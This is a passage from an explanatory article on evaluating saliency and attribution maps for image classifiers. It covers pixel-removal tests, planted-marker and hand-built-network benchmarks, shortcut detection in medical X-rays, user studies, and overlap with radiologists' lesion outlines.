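The test keeps only the pixels with the largest or smallest gradients, sets all others to zero and trains a new network on what is left. If new networks reach 70% accuracy with the top tenth of the pixels and 60% with the bottom tenth, the score is the difference, 10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

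Among ordinary networks, small fully connected ones trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, had positive scores at every fraction below 100%. Similar networks trained on Fashion-MNIST did no better than a random ranking. Residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores for k below 40%. Adversarially trained networks did much better. On SVHN, with a tenth of the pixels, they scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than ordinary ones. Training against stronger attacks raised the scores on all four datasets.

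Leakage is a plausible reason for poor scores, since objects appear in different places in different photographs. But it would mostly mix useless pixels in with the useful ones and push the score towards zero, so the negative scores need further explanation. The shape of the kept area may partly explain them, because a new network can sometimes identify the class from the outline of a mask, as Rong and colleagues showed for removed pixels. This could also favour adversarially trained networks if their maps trace objects more cleanly. Shape is probably not the full explanation, because Shah and colleagues got broadly similar results without retraining, though these were less consistent across architectures.

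### A planted marker

Another way to know the right answer is to give a network an easy shortcut. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small network to tell cats from cars, using 300 CIFAR-10 pictures of each. He then trained a second network on the same pictures, but with a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top-left corner of every car picture. For both networks, he recorded how often the brightest point of the map fell in that corner area, which would happen about 2% of the time by chance.

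| Network | Test pictures | Accuracy | Gradient map peaks in the corner | Grad-CAM peaks in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | Clean | 86.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Trained without the marker | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The accuracies show that the second network relies on the marker, because it loses 35 points when the marker is missing. (The marked test pictures must have the marker only on cars. A network that takes the marker for a car could not reach 98% if the cats had it too.)

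The two zeros are the control, and they show that a white square does not attract the brightest point of the map by itself, so the 96% and 100% reflect what the second network learned. This is a better result than Clark and colleagues got with their watermark, which maps highlighted even in networks trained without watermarks. However, the two tests measure different things, because Clark and colleagues measured how much importance fell on the watermark, and a map can give an area a lot of importance without peaking there.

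The figures for clean pictures, 56% and 92%, are harder to interpret because the corner contains nothing unusual. For the gradient map, this resembles the leakage in BlockMNIST. Adding a white square to the corner would change the network's answer, so a large derivative there is not a mistake. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the marker is absent, since it averages the gradients over a whole feature map, which smooths out pixel noise. That makes sense for an engineer looking for shortcuts, who would notice that the maps for picture after picture peak in the same empty corner.

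It makes less sense for someone who wants to know why the network classified a particular picture as a cat. Whether the corner matters in that picture depends on the baseline. It matters a great deal compared with a white square, because the missing marker may be the reason for the answer, but it probably hardly matters compared with another piece of ordinary background.

### Networks with hand-set weights

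Even with designed data, a trained network may not use every clue. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on pictures in which objects in the centre and objects near the edge were both meant to determine the label. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects near the edge. A faithful map would leave the centre dark, but a test that required both kinds of object to be highlighted would mark that map as wrong.

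They therefore set a network's weights by hand. Each picture contains patches of several colours on a dark grey background, and the network counts the pixels of each colour. To recognise one exact colour, it combines ReLUs into three functions, one each for red, green and blue. Each function equals 1 at the target brightness and 0 at every other whole-number brightness. The network adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU, so only an exact match gives 1. The logit for a colour is the number of matching pixels, so every pixel in a patch is equally relevant. Pixels of the target colour raise its probability, pixels of the other patch colours lower it, and the background has no effect.

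A map passed if it scored at least 0.5 on a measure that combines precision (the share of the map's importance that falls on relevant pixels) with recall (how fully the map covers them). Integrated gradients and a sliding patch passed when the baseline was the true background colour, with a brightness of 20 in each channel, but failed when it was black, although people can hardly see the difference between the two colours. Integrated gradients leave the background blank when the baseline matches it.

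Other methods had different weaknesses:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Found the pixels that raise the score, but with blurred edges |
| Extremal perturbations | Found them too, but included many irrelevant pixels |
| DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) | Found the relevant pixels, but often gave them the wrong sign |
| LIME | Passed or failed depending on how a separate program divided the picture into segments |

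Zhang and colleagues also used this network to check the removal tests themselves. They built one version that reacts unpredictably to colours outside its design, as a trained network might react to unfamiliar pictures. They then ranked the attribution methods by their insertion and deletion scores and compared these rankings with the one based on the right answer. These are the rank correlations:

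| Test | Network that ignores unfamiliar colours | Network that reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The insertion test agreed only moderately with the right answer even for the well-behaved network. The drop to 0.02 shows that the test can fail badly, but the researchers designed the unpredictable reaction, so it doesn't show how badly the test fails on real classifiers.

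The hand-built network's output also probably changes more abruptly than that of most trained networks. On the straight line from the background to the orange colour (255, 127, 0), the detector for that orange outputs zero until the last 1/362 of the way. A method that fails on this network might therefore do better on a trained one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. They also point out that although passing the test proves little, a single failure refutes the claim that a method is faithful for every network.

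### Shortcuts nobody suspected

In these experiments, the testers knew what the map should highlight. The chest X-ray classifier for COVID-19 is a more realistic case, because the group behind iGOS++ had not expected its masks to highlight printed characters. Grad-CAM had missed them. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the network was trained on more than 10,000 X-rays. To check whether the network used the characters, the group blurred everything else in the images, and it still classified some patients as having COVID-19. After the group removed the characters from the data, classifiers did significantly better on new images.

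The follow-up test makes this case convincing. But one success doesn't show how often maps miss a shortcut, because researchers who notice nothing odd have nothing to report. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this more systematically in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training sets, they tied one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test each network, they added the shortcut to pictures the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if its answer changed to the tied class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

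They then compared maps by structural similarity. The "ideal map" in this table, for bone age and the hospital tag, highlights only the tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged pictures: shortcut network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged pictures: normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
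| Untagged pictures: shortcut network and normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The shortcut network's maps highlight the tag, but the maps of the normal network, which doesn't use the tag, are almost as similar to the ideal map. For dog breeds, plain gradient maps were closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the shortcut network (0.71). An engineer who sees a bright tag on such a map therefore can't tell whether the network relies on it.

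The comparison of untagged pictures represents the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the shortcut. By their rule of thumb, however, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did look different with three of the four methods. The engineer couldn't use this difference, because she has only one of the two networks. Part of the difference may also come from retraining alone, as in the label test.

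All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it. A blur is a change in texture over a large area, so there is no single object for a map to highlight.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic than the work it responds to, and argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. Both compare explanations from networks with and without a shortcut. This comparison can show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but someone with only one network still has to notice it in that network's explanations.

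### What people do with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told some of them that the network might rely on a shortcut. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines, and a method that picks out the most influential training pictures. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

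| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut network. The SmoothGrad maps helped somewhat even without a warning, lowering the shortcut network's rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the normal network's at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a classifier with that rating may still go into use.

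Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what the network will do. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* recommends this over asking them to name the object, because people are usually good at that without help. In one of the group's studies, participants had to predict the network's behaviour on partly covered pictures. Each picture had several regions that were enough on their own for a confident answer. Participants who used Grad-CAM or I-GOS maps did slightly worse than those who had no map. A diagram of several sufficient regions, which also showed what happened when patches were missing, raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, though participants needed about 70% more time.

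These pictures were the hardest case for a single map, so the result may be less pronounced for ordinary pictures. Still, the group reports that in many of its studies, simple maps made people trust a network more without helping them predict its output, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without a map and then again with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the images a second time. A fairer design would provide maps for half of the images on the first reading.

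### Comparing maps with expert outlines

Radiologists can also provide a kind of right answer by outlining the disease in each image. Researchers then measure how well the map and outline overlap, usually by dividing the area they share by the area that at least one of them covers. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, uses this measure to compare several versions of Grad-CAM on chest X-rays.

The results vary widely. In the lung study, the average overlap was 0.72, and the brightest point of the map fell on the lesion in 91% of cases. For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D network. Only 37 highlighted a slice of the scan that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* found that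 the overlap on chest X-rays also varied substantially across five training runs that differed only in their initial weights.

A good match does not prove that a map is faithful. A program that outlines the most prominent object in a picture could score well without using the network. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that its research group had relied on excitation backpropagation, which did well at placing the map's peak on the object. Later research found that such maps tend to follow strong edges, whether or not the classification depends on them. Conversely, a faithful map will score badly if the network relies on something outside the outline. The most faithful map of the COVID-19 classifier, for example, would have had almost no overlap with the diseased lung.

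*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (May 2026) shows how difficult such scores are to interpret. It compares 11 networks and five attribution methods on pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays. One of its scores takes as many top-ranked pixels as the outline contains and reports the share that falls inside. A random ranking would score about the same as the outline's share of the picture, which gives a useful point of comparison:

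| Pictures | Random ranking | Range of scores | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.30 | 0.29–0.46 | 0.85–1.00 |
| COVID-19 | 0.18 | 0.20–0.38 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) | 0.014 | 0.009–0.033 | 0.77–0.87 |

Even for nearly perfect classifiers, many maps barely beat a random ranking. The largest network scored significantly better in only 11 of the 90 comparisons of network size. Smaller networks matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. These results do not show that the maps of larger networks are equally or less faithful, because a larger network may make more use of the surroundings.

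Pretraining makes the difference between the two criteria clearer. Randomising ten layers changed the gradient maps of a pretrained ResNet-50 almost completely. They scored 0.998 on a scale where 1 means no correlation with the original maps, compared with 0.848 for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. The pretrained network's maps evidently depended more on what it had learned. Yet pretraining improved the match with the outlines in 15 of 60 comparisons, failed to improve it or made it worse in 15, and made no significant difference in 30.

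The pneumothorax classifiers may rely on cues outside the outlined areas, as the study suggests, but the maps could also be wrong. The outlines cover only 1.4% of the picture on average, so a map that is off by a few pixels can miss them entirely. Filling in the outlined area, as the mammography audit did with lesions, would help show which explanation is right. If the classifier's score drops sharply, the network uses the area and the maps have missed it. If the score hardly changes, the maps may be correct in highlighting other areas.
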